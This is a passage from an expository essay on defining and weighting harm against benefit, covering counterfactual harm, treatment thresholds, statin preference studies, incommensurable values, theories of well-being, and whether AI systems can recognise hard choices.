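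Pre-emption causes difficulty even when everyone agrees on the default. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by comparing outcomes only along chosen causal paths. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, with her stealing nothing, and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen either. Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the result, and they want a principled way of choosing.

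Their own definition uses a default level of well-being rather than a default action. An action harms someone if that person ends up below the default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test of causation lets a modeller hold other facts fixed, so it handles the case of Alice and Eve too.

Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, would need ten seconds to react to a warning, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less severely than the crash would have. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car has harmed him, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob believes that he could have avoided both the fence and the other car if the system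 had warned him. If he is right, and a warning is included among the alternatives, the car has strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not claim to settle this dispute, but they identify it as a disagreement about which alternatives to include.

They also criticise default actions. A doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the calculated harm is zero, although the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues could reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that no treatment is the natural one here. Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition counts harmless actions as harmful. Suppose an officer leaves a soldier to drown in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue,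 and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies either way. But if one holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him.

The more important difference for a designer is that the rival definition considers every alternative. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends that definition to amounts of harm, measured by how far a person's actual well-being falls below the default level or the level they would have had under the alternative, whichever is lower. If survival is the default level, and Y saves 35 patients and kills 10 as before, X harms those who die under it but would have lived under Y, and Y harms those who die under it but would have lived under X. Since Y has 75 survivors and X has 70, X harms five more people than Y. Y is now better on both survival and harm,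 so it wins at every positive *λ*, whereas X won at any *λ* above 0.5 when the default action was no treatment.

The result is an instance of a general rule. If the same people exist under every option, and each person's harm is the gap between their well-being and the most that any available option would have given them, then total harm equals a fixed number minus total well-being. Minimising harm is then the same as maximising well-being. The two goals differ when the designer measures gains and losses from a fixed default action and gives them different weights.

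### A drug dose with and without harm aversion

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on the antipsychotic aripiprazole. They used a dose-response curve from Crippa and Orsini's *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (2016), which pooled five randomised trials of 1,581 patients on doses from 0 to 30 mg a day. The trials measured improvement on a standard scale of 30 symptoms. The pooled curve peaks at 19.3 mg, where patients improve by 10.4 points more than on a placebo, and then declines slightly.

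Richens and colleagues measured the patient's well-being by the improvement in symptoms and used a dose of zero as the default, so harm was the amount by which the drug left symptoms worse than they would have been without it. At *λ* = 0 the best dose was 19.3 mg, the peak of the curve, and at *λ* = 100 it was 17.3 mg. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so slightly lower doses lose little of the benefit. By their calculation, lowering the dose enough to lose 0.2% of the drug's effect would halve the expected harm, and losing 2% would reduce it by 90%.

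Almost anyone would accept those terms, but the harm was already tiny. The paper's formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at the peak, against a net improvement of 10.4, which is why even a *λ* of 100 moves the dose by only 2 mg. The paper justifies such a large value on the basis that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

The harm estimate has a more serious problem. It depends on how much patients' responses vary, but it uses variances from Crippa and Orsini that describe uncertainty about the *average* response to each dose, not differences between patients. The result is closer to a measure of the risk that the drug does worse than a placebo on average. The calculation also treats the curve's two coefficients as independent, although Crippa and Orsini estimated a negative covariance between them. Ignoring that covariance raises the standard deviation at the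 peak from about 1.5 points to about 4. With the smaller figure, the expected harm would be practically zero.

The outcome also didn't include side effects, which are probably what most patients would mean by the harm of an antipsychotic. Crippa and Orsini had side effects in mind when they pointed out that about 10.4 mg gives 80% of the maximum effect. The study illustrates how harm aversion can change a setting, but its numbers are not suitable for choosing a dose.

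### Should harm count for more than lost benefit?

A designer who has settled on a definition and a default still has to choose *λ*. Richens and colleagues take medicine's traditional maxim, "first, do no harm", to mean that a doctor's duty not to harm patients takes priority over the duty to benefit them.

One argument for a positive *λ* is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river does something worse than a passer-by who fails to pull the stranger out, even if the stranger drowns in both cases. Under Y, the doctor's drug kills ten people, whereas under X the disease causes all the deaths. A related argument is that a claim to help is weaker than a claim not to be harmed, as most people think. The ten patients whom Y kills could complain that the doctor took away lives they would otherwise have had, while a patient whom X fails to save can complain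 only of not receiving enough help.

These arguments support giving harm some extra weight, but they do not determine how much. Some people, including Claude Bernard, have treated "do not harm" as a limit rather than a weight, which amounts to making *λ* infinite in the formula. If Y saved all 50 patients who would have died and killed one of the others, 99 people would survive, but the limit would still require X, with 70 survivors. A limit this strict would also rule out most surgery, since almost any operation occasionally kills someone who would have lived without it. Its defenders usually restrict it, for example to harms that the patient has not agreed to risk.

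Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, would reply that a death is equally bad whether a drug or a disease causes it. If Y saves 35 patients, a designer with *λ* = 1 still chooses X, and five more people in every hundred die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes this objection to counterfactual approaches in general. It argues that when the outcome is death, the policy selected by such an approach will generally lead to more deaths than one based only on what experiments can measure. It quotes two critics, Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings, but the choice between X and a more effective Y is presumably controversial.

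The consequentialist can also answer the argument about claims. Before treatment, nobody knows whom Y would kill. Each patient has a 75% chance of surviving with Y and a 70% chance with X, so each has reason to choose Y for their own sake. A doctor who gives them Y does not seem to have sacrificed them for others. This answer is convincing if all the patients face the same odds and agree to the risk. It is much weaker if the deaths fall mainly on an identifiable group, such as older patients, while others get the benefit.

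Some philosophers give harm a larger role and hold that, at least in certain choices, an option is wrong only if it results in harm. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, examines these theories in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people exist, who they are and how well off they are. The simplest version requires agents to minimise total harm, measured against the best available alternative for each person. Campbell discusses a case with three options:

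| Option | Anne's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

The theory requires option 1, although option 2 is better for Anne and gives Bob a good life. Option 2 counts as very harmful to Bob only because option 3, which nobody should choose, would have given him 1,000. If option 3 were unavailable, the theory would require option 2.

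More sophisticated theories avoid this result, but Campbell proves that they have other problems. Any theory that always permits harmless options must do at least one of four things:

- permit an agent to create only miserable lives when they could have created only good ones
- require an agent to give someone a worse life just to avoid giving them a better one that could have been improved
- permit an option that does arbitrarily more harm to arbitrarily many more people than the alternatives
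- leave the agent with no permissible option in some cases.

The proof relies on people whose existence depends on the choice. It therefore does not show that a health service is wrong to give extra weight to harm among its existing patients, but it does count against treating the avoidance of harm as the whole of ethics.

For such a service, the default and *λ* can matter as much as the exchange rate. In the earlier table of five settings, the doctor with a rate of 1/9 would choose C. Suppose this rate gives no extra weight to harm, so *λ* is 0. If the doctor then adopts a *λ* of 2 and uses "no treatment" as the default, unnecessary treatments are harms and count three times as much. The rate rises to 1/3, and the stricter setting B becomes the best choice.

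Suppose instead that the service currently treats everyone, and the doctor takes that as the default. The harms are now the needed treatments that the new system withholds, so these count three times as much. The rate for unnecessary treatments falls to 1/27, and the more lenient setting D is best. In all three cases, the doctor has the same view of how good or bad each treatment is for the patient who receives it.

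## Is there a best balance for one person?

If a person can state a single exchange rate between benefit and harm, *w*, which already includes any extra weight they give to harm, the best setting for them is easy to calculate. But many people can't give such a number, and some philosophers think that for certain choices no such number exists.

### From an exchange rate to a threshold

Consider a patient who needs the treatment with probability *p*. Treating them has an expected benefit of *p*, since a needed treatment counts as one unit, and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*w*. These are equal when

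*p* = (1 − *p*)*w*, or *p* = *w*/(1 + *w*)

This value of *p* is the threshold probability, the chance of needing an intervention at which a person is indifferent between having it and not. Above the threshold, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, so the person should accept it. The doctor with a rate of 1/9 has a threshold of 10%, which fits that doctor's willingness to do ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer.

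Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace the formula to two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who defined the benefit of treatment as the difference it makes to someone with the disease, and the harm as the difference it makes to someone without it. Treating and not treating have equal expected value when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Because *w* is the harm divided by the benefit, this is the same threshold. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a diagnostic test with risks of its own. A doctor then needs two thresholds, and should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between them, and treat without testing above the higher one.

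A person's threshold depends on facts about the treatment as well as on their values. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke. Someone who considers the two events equally bad should take the drug if their risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the threshold by how bad the patient considers the side effect relative to the disease. A patient who considers it twice as bad would have thresholds of 20% for the weaker drug and 10% for the stronger one. So two patients who both name 10% may have different values if they also have different beliefs about how well the drug works. When patients name different thresholds, a doctor should check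 whether they disagree about the drug before concluding that they have different values.

Vickers and his colleague Elkin used the threshold to compare diagnostic tests and prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure is

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − *w* × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Sensitivity is the share of people needing treatment whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves out. Prevalence is the share of the group who need treatment. The hypothetical test from the first section has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, and the prevalence is 10%. At a rate of 1/9, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03. This is the earlier score of 30 divided by 1,000 people, so net benefit is *B* − *wH* per person.

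A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, which lets a researcher compare methods without knowing a patient's *w*. In the hypothetical biopsy study that Vickers and colleagues describe, one prediction model does best at every threshold from about 3% to 20%, the highest they consider reasonable for that cancer. Patients whose thresholds fall in this range could agree to use the model, but they would still disagree about which threshold to apply.

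### Ann, Ben and Cara

Ann would accept two unnecessary treatments in exchange for one needed treatment, Ben ten, and Cara fifty. The table shows which of the five settings introduced earlier is best for each person.

| Person | *w* | Threshold probability | Best setting | Score of that setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 33% | B | 40 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 9% | C | 70 |
| Cara | 0.02 | 2% | D | 88 |

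These results depend on what share of the people added by each more lenient setting need treatment. Setting A treats 50 people, of whom 80% need it. B adds 80 people, of whom 37.5% need it, C adds another 105, of whom 14% need it, and D adds another 210, of whom 5% need it. Ann's threshold is 33%, so she accepts the move to B but not the move to C. Ben accepts the move to C but not the move to D. Cara accepts the move to D but would not treat the remaining 555 people, since fewer than 1% of them need it.

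Judging a setting by everyone it treats, rather than by the people it adds, can give the wrong answer. Under C, 85 of the 235 people treated (36%) need treatment, which is above Ann's threshold. C is still worse than B for her, because too few of the 105 people it adds need treatment.

If the service can place its threshold anywhere and its estimates are accurate, the best setting for each person is their own threshold probability. The estimates must be accurate in absolute terms, not just rank patients correctly. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%. If Ben were that patient, he would decline a treatment that he should accept by his own standards.

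### What patients prefer

Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes but can raise the risk of diabetes. Guidelines recommend them to people whose risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years exceeds a fixed threshold, which *Should statin guidelines consider patient preferences?* puts at 7.5% to 10%.

In *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular events in people with HIV*, Yebyo, Günthard and colleagues (2025) calculated how this threshold should vary with what patients care about. They used North American medical records to imitate a trial, matching 8,272 people who started statins with 14,332 similar people who had a medical reason to take them but did not. Those who started statins had a 21% lower rate of cardiovascular disease and a 12% higher rate of diabetes.

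The team then gave each outcome a weight from 0, for no concern, to 1, for the worst outcome. Most of the weights came from a survey of people without HIV in Ethiopia and Switzerland, who gave cardiovascular disease about 0.74 and diabetes about 0.25. The team multiplied each change in risk by its weight and added the results to get one number for the balance of benefit and harm. They repeated the calculation 100,000 times to allow for statistical uncertainty, and looked for the risk at which benefits exceeded harms in at least 60% of the repetitions. On average, that risk was 13.8%.

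This threshold fell from 20.9% to 11.6% as the weight on cardiovascular disease rose from 0.5 to 1, and rose from 12.5% to 25.5% as the weight on diabetes went from 0 to 1. A patient with a 15% risk should therefore take statins under some of these weights but not others. Changing the weight on cognitive impairment from 0 to 1 moved the threshold only from 14.2% to 16.0%, because the condition was rare and statins had little effect on it. Patients could therefore disagree completely about how bad cognitive impairment is and still have good reason to make the same choice about statins.

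These varied weights were hypothetical, so the study shows how much preferences could matter but doesn't measure how much patients' preferences differ. Its average threshold also depends heavily on evidence from outside the matched records. Yebyo and colleagues took the effect of statins on the liver from earlier research on the general population, and by a rough calculation from the study's inputs, liver problems contribute about twice as much weighted harm as diabetes. Their 2019 model of that population gave thresholds between 14% and 22%, depending on age and sex. The University of Zurich reported thresholds from it of 14% for men and 17% for women in their early forties.

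Brodney, Valentine and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence that patients differ. In *Patient Preference Distribution for Use of Statin Therapy*, they gave 304 adults personalised information about the benefits and harms of statins and recorded whether they would want them. In every group with a ten-year cardiovascular risk below 20%, no more than 51% did. Three-quarters of a group wanted the drug only when the group's minimum risk reached 20%. Some of this variation may reflect misunderstanding or different beliefs about side effects, but Brodney and colleagues found no threshold that would justify giving everyone the same advice.

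### If the rate changes

A person's rate may also change after they have stated it. Because there are only five settings, their best setting may stay the same. Ben's best setting is C at any rate between 0.05 and 0.167, so it would still be C if he came to dislike unnecessary treatments 50% more. But for someone with a rate of 0.16, a slight increase would make B better.

When settings vary continuously, any change in the rate changes the best setting, but after a small change the old setting is usually almost as good. In the earlier dose example, the best dose for a patient with a rate of 1 is 5 mg. If the rate later rises to 1.1, the best dose falls to about 4.8 mg, but staying at 5 mg gives a score only a quarter of one percent below the highest possible.

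Larger changes are a bigger problem, and illness itself may cause them. *Harms versus benefits in medicine* (John, 2021) cites a study in which 54% of 153 people with moderate to severe disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. People without disabilities often expect such lives to go much worse. The study didn't follow the same people from before they became disabled, so it can't show that anyone's rate changed. But it gives some reason to think that a healthy person choosing a threshold may consider a condition worse than they would if they had it. That person would have one best setting at their present rate and another at their later rate, and the net-benefit formula can't determine which rate to use.

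### When a person has no exchange rate

The standard example of a choice between two values with no exchange rate comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a student of his had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his mother. Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he could still have found neither option better.

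Two options may not be equally good for a person even if he thinks neither is better. Philosophers check this with the small-improvement test, which *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies to someone choosing between careers as an accountant and as a musician. Suppose this person thinks neither career is better, and the accounting firm then offers another $500 a year. The new offer is better than the old one, so if the two careers had been equally good, it would also be better than the musician's job. Many people would still not prefer the new offer to the musician's job, and for them the careers were not equally good.

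The test works for the health service too. For someone with a rate of exactly 1/6, settings B and C tie, and one extra needed treatment under C would be enough to make C better. If a patient finds neither setting better, and one extra needed treatment doesn't change this, then B and C are incommensurable for that patient: neither is better and they are not equally good. The patient lacks a complete ordering of the settings. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options "incomparable" and keeps "incommensurable" for abstract values.)

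Whether two options are incommensurable for a person depends on that person's preferences between them. Benefit and harm can be commensurable for someone even though they are different kinds of thing. Apples and oranges also differ in kind, as Wang points out, but a shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Ben has no difficulty comparing needed and unnecessary treatments.

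A person without an exact rate may still have a rough one. Wang adopts a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose any rate from 0.1 to 0.3 is permissible for the patient. At 0.1, C beats B by 70 to 64, and at 0.3, B beats C by 52 to 40. One extra needed treatment would add a point to C at both rates without changing either result. C would need more than 12 extra needed treatments to beat B at every permissible rate.

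The patient can still reject A, D and E, since B beats A and C beats both D and E at every rate from 0.1 to 0.3. If the permissible rates ran only from 0.07 to 0.15, C would be best at all of them, and the patient would have a single best setting without an exact exchange rate.

With the wider range, B and C are optimal only in the weak sense that no available setting is better than either one. A finite list always has such a setting if preferences don't run in a circle, because a person who keeps moving to a better setting must eventually stop. But an optimum normally means a setting at least as good as every other, and neither B nor C is at least as good as the other.

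### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang describes these cases differently. Theories of choice usually assume that, of two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang adds another relation, being "on a par". As Wang summarises her view, options are on a par when the values behind them lie in the same "neighbourhood" but have no precise exchange rate. On this view, the accountant's and the musician's careers are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

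On Chang's view, someone who faces two equally good options can toss a coin, but someone whose options are on a par should commit to one of them, for example by becoming a person who puts artistic pleasure ahead of financial security. The commitment gives them a new reason, so they can then choose rationally. Wang agrees that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but thinks that tossing a coin is sometimes fine, for example to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Tossing a coin would seem wrong in the case of Sartre's student.

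A patient who finds B and C on a par might commit to avoiding unnecessary procedures and arrive at a rate of 0.25, which makes B best. But the patient could have committed to catching more disease and ended up with C, and neither commitment would have been a mistake. Studying the two settings beforehand could not have shown that B was the optimum, because B became the optimum only when the patient made the commitment to avoid unnecessary procedures.

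### Can an optimising system recognise a hard choice?

Chang thinks AI designers have overlooked hard choices. She cites the philosopher Bryce Goodman, who argued that such choices place a "hard limit" on machines that make decisions. In her view, a machine that chooses on people's behalf should face hard choices as people do, and should stop and wait for human input when it meets one.

Wang agrees that current systems can't identify incommensurable options, but argues this from how optimisation works. A system that maximises a weighted sum gives each option a number. Either two numbers are equal or one is larger, so the scores can't represent a pair of options when neither is better and they aren't equally good. For example, B and C both score 60 at a rate of 1/6, whether the patient is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

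A Pareto frontier can include clear preferences, ties and hard choices without distinguishing them, so listing it doesn't solve the problem. Choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake is easy, but both options are undominated because only the second includes cake. The shopper's two baskets of fruit are also both undominated, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable. Looking for options that a system chooses with nearly equal probability doesn't help either, because the options may be equally good or the system may lack information.

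Chatbots can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because a language model predicts text and does not weigh objectives of its own. He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which options people find incommensurable, but doubts that enough people could label examples reliably, since few can distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. This practical doubt is the stronger of his two points, because a health service that wants to refer hard choices to patients needs to know which choices the patients find hard, not whether the software does.

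Wang also objects that Goodman and Chang do not specify which kinds of AI they mean, and that Goodman, the more technical of the two, covers only two methods of machine learning. He thinks they fail to explain why AI should recognise hard choices when people have long used ordinary software that doesn't. Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, and Wang denies that any current AI responds to reasons. He adds that neither makes a constructive proposal.

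The last criticism seems unfair, because stopping to ask a person is a proposal. Wang's real objection is that this would often be impractical, since a self-driving car can't hand every difficult decision to its driver. Asking would work much better for a health service that sets its threshold once and has months to consult people.

Wang says the problem matters partly because systems learn people's values from their choices. A traveller who chooses Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after deliberating. A system that sees only the choice can't tell which is true. Similarly, an analyst who saw a patient choose B over C would infer a rate above 1/6, but a patient who had picked arbitrarily would have no such rate.

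As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving a system several sets of weights, each representing one permissible way of trading off its objectives. The system chooses an option if it scores highest under every set, and reports a hard choice if no option does. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the sets rank B and C differently, and they still do after C gains one needed treatment, so this design passes the small-improvement test. Because each part of the proposed system is an ordinary optimiser, the limitation seems to apply to systems with a single score, not to optimisation in general.

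One gap in the proposal is that a designer might use the same two rates for a patient who has a definite rate but doesn't know what it is. Wang insists that ignorance and incommensurability are different, and says his proposal assumes there is no single correct set of weights. But the system's output would be identical in both cases, so someone else would have to determine whether its disagreement reflected ignorance or incommensurability.

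### Is the difficulty only ignorance or vagueness?

Some philosophers hold that in a hard choice one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person simply doesn't know which. Wang describes this as a minority position and does not argue against it. The small-improvement test can't refute it. Someone who can't judge which of two large jars contains more coins still can't judge after one coin is added to the first, even though either one jar contains more or they contain the same number. Sartre's student could also know all the consequences of each option and still not know how much each one matters, so knowing the consequences doesn't refute the view either.

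If this view is right, a best setting exists for every person, although they may never discover which it is. A designer might then average each setting's scores over the possible rates. Suppose the patient's true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Measured in needed treatments, B averages 58 and C averages 55, so B seems better. If the designer instead converts the scores into unnecessary treatments, dividing each by *w* before averaging, B gets about 407 and C about 417, so C seems better. The choice of unit changes the ranking here, although it would not if the rate were known. A designer who treats the problem as ignorance of the true rate therefore needs a reason for choosing one unit over the other, as well as probabilities for the rates.

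Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think that incommensurability is a kind of vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, B may be neither clearly better than C nor clearly not better. The implications depend on the theory of vagueness. On one theory, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody knows, so B either is or is not better than C, and we are ignorant of which. On another, called supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise.

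Suppose that each rate from 0.1 to 0.3 is an acceptable way of making "better" precise for the patient. "B is best" is true at some of these rates and false at others, so on this theory it is neither true nor false. But at every rate, some setting has the highest score, so "some setting is best" is true, even though no particular setting can truthfully be called best. A proof that an optimum exists for this patient would be correct but would not help the service choose. "Exactly one setting is best" would not be true, because B and C tie when the rate is 1/6.

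### Choosing the weights

Hardin's more practical reply, mentioned earlier, is that comparing unlike goods requires only a criterion and a set of weights. In his example, natural selection, the criterion is survival, which determines whether a species does better by being small and easy to hide or large and powerful. He thought people already weigh unlike goods unconsciously, and start to argue only when someone makes the weights explicit.

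Hardin was right that weights make a decision possible. If the patient adopts a rate of 0.2, B scores highest. But at 0.12 C would score highest, and both rates are permissible. Natural selection needs no one to choose survival as its criterion, whereas a patient or a designer has to decide what to count and by how much. John makes a related point about health economists, who convert different illnesses to a common scale before adding them up. He thinks this conversion is an ethical judgement about how bad each illness is, not a measurement of an objective feature of it. Hardin said that no one had yet worked out an acceptable theory of weighting, though he thought the problem could be solved in principle.

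A health service still has a good reason to adopt a rate. Suppose one without a rate starts with the improved version of C, which gives 86 needed treatments and 150 unnecessary ones. At its first annual review, it switches to B, which seems permissible because neither setting is better. A year later, when the improved version is no longer available, it switches to the original C, which again seems permissible. It now gives one fewer needed treatment than when it started, and just as many unnecessary ones. It could have avoided this loss by keeping track of what it had given up, or by using the same rate at both reviews. Any rate from 0.1 to 0.3 would have worked, so the argument supports having a rate but gives no reason to choose one that leads to B over one that leads to C.

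## Does disagreement about benefit show that no setting is correct?

A health service that adopts an exchange rate of 0.2 has a best setting at that rate, but a critic can ask why anyone else should accept the rate. Written out as an argument, the objection from perspective runs:

1. What benefits a person depends on that person's preferences or perspective.
2. People's preferences and perspectives differ.
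3. A setting is optimal only relative to some measure of benefit and harm.
4. Therefore no setting is optimal for everyone.

In the statin survey by Brodney and colleagues, people with similar risks made different choices, which makes premise 2 hard to deny. Premise 3 follows from the meaning of "optimal", since an optimum is the highest or lowest value of something.

The conclusion that no setting is correct can mean that no single setting is best by every person's own measure. Even that follows from disagreement only if people differ enough to need different settings, as Ann, Ben and Cara do. But objectors often make the stronger claim that there is no fact about which setting the service should use.

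### Does benefit depend on preference?

A benefit raises a person's well-being, which is how well their life goes for them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's division of theories of well-being into three kinds, then proposes a broader classification. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even if people do not want them.

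The theories disagree about the citizen who would rather not receive a letter warning of a high risk of illness. Suppose the letter would cause her months of worry but also lead her to a doctor in time to prevent the illness. A hedonist compares the worry with the suffering it prevents, and considers her opinion of the letter only if it affects how she feels. A desire theorist asks whether she cares more about not knowing or about staying healthy. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge and health as goods says the letter benefits her in both ways, however much she resents it. Premise 1 is therefore true on desire theories, only partly true on hedonism, and false on many objective list theories.

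The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains why desire theories became popular. Economists found pleasure hard to measure but could infer people's preferences from their choices. Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine" gave philosophers another reason to favour these theories. The machine could give someone the experience of writing a great novel without their writing one. Many people would refuse to be plugged in for life, which suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences.

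A person's present desires can be a poor guide to their good. The encyclopedia describes an adolescent who is so angry with his mother that he wants to shoot himself to punish her. He would clearly be better off putting the gun down. A desire theorist can reply that a person's good depends on fulfilling their desires over their whole life. Parfit answered by imagining a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning. Taking the drug would fulfil thousands of desires over a lifetime without seeming to make that life better. The theorist can then give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

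Desire theories need another revision to handle misinformed preferences. A young man who has lived in a monastery since childhood might choose to stay rather than leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what those other lives are like, and one of them might suit him better. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires that a person would have if fully informed. This standard would discount a patient's refusal of a biopsy based on the false belief that biopsies spread cancer.

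Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the few options they have, are harder to correct. Someone who has lived with pain for years may have stopped wanting relief. On the encyclopedia's version of the informed-desire theory, fulfilling a desire benefits her only if she actually has it. If she does not want relief now, relieving her pain would not count as a benefit, even if she would want relief once she knew it was possible, and that is hard to believe.

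Some desires also seem misguided even when the person knows all the facts. John Rawls imagined a brilliant, fully informed mathematician who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others conclude that wanting something does not make it good. The encyclopedia favours Aristotle's view that people desire things because they think them good, rather than the reverse. The patient who wants to catch a cancer early for her children's sake seems to fit this description. If Aristotle was right, her preference is evidence of what would benefit her but doesn't make it beneficial.

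Objective list theories seem élitist. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. This brings back part of premise 1. An agreed list would still not settle the exchange rate. Even if the letter is good for the citizen, the city may have no right to send it. According to the encyclopedia, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold an élitist view of what is good for people and oppose all paternalism.

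### What follows if benefit does depend on preference?

Suppose premise 1 is true, and the city must send the letter to all 100 people at high risk or to none of them. Seventy would be glad to get it and would gain five units each, while thirty would resent it and would lose two units each. Sending the letter is then better than not sending it by 350 − 60 = 290 units.

Preference utilitarians hold that the best option is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. On their view it is a fact that the city should send the letter, and an official who would hate to receive one has to accept this as much as an official who would be grateful. If the thirty instead minded by twenty units each, the total would be 350 − 600, or −250, and the city should not send it. The best option changes when people's preferences change, but officials can still be wrong about which option is best.

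The thirty people are still worse off by their own measure, so the letter is not best for each person. But the example shows that there can be a fact about what to do even when benefits vary from person to person. An objector can reply that nobody can measure one person's gratitude in the same units as another's resentment. That is a serious problem for preference utilitarians, but none of premises 1 to 3 is about comparisons between people, so the objector would have to add a premise about them.

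### Whose interests and whose values?

"Perspective" can refer to whose gains and losses a designer includes, or to whose values determine what is a gain and how large it is. When parents decide whether to vaccinate a child, they may consider only the child's interests but judge those interests by their own values.

A 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva found that researchers who spoke of aligning AI with human values typically meant, when pressed, the values of the user. In the post's example, an AI assistant sent to collect a user's medicine should queue and pay, even if stealing it would be quicker, because the pharmacy and the other customers have interests too. An assistant that learned a user's hatred of other people and acted on it would be following the user's values, but it would be terrible for everyone else.

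In the health service, a doctor who applies a rate of 1/9 to everyone may count all patients' interests equally but use only the doctor's own values. A patient could reasonably object to the use of the doctor's values, but could not claim to have been ignored. Asking each patient for a rate would address that objection, but it could still leave out other people whose interests are affected, such as those waiting for the same clinic.

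### One decision or many?

People may also reach different answers depending on whether they consider one decision or many together. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A single bet has an expected gain of $50 and a 50% chance of a loss. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%.

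Samuelson thought his colleague was making a mistake. He proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they must also refuse the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, this person would rather not take the last bet. They therefore prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

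For example, suppose a man's distress doubles with every $100 he loses and halves with every $100 he gains. One bet leaves his distress at either twice or a quarter of its previous level, an average of 1.125 times, so he refuses. Each further bet multiplies the average by 1.125 again, so a hundred bets raise it more than 100,000-fold. The losing series are rare, but they are so bad for him that they outweigh all the others.

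Few people feel losses that intensely, and the theorem does not cover someone who would accept the single bet if they were somewhat richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, notes that some behavioural researchers reject Samuelson's conclusion altogether. They think it is misguided to turn down a long series of good bets out of faith in expected utility theory.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that the user of an automated system may face a single decision, while its designer or regulator settles thousands at once. Thoma calls the question of whom the system acts for the "moral proxy problem".

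In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. She thinks a human coordinator facing this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue, although the other saves 1.5 people on average. A designer who settles a hundred such cases would save 100 people with the cautious rule and an expected 150 with the risky one. Each risky rescue saves either two more people than the certain one or one fewer. These are the odds of Samuelson's bet, so the risky rule again has about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer people overall.

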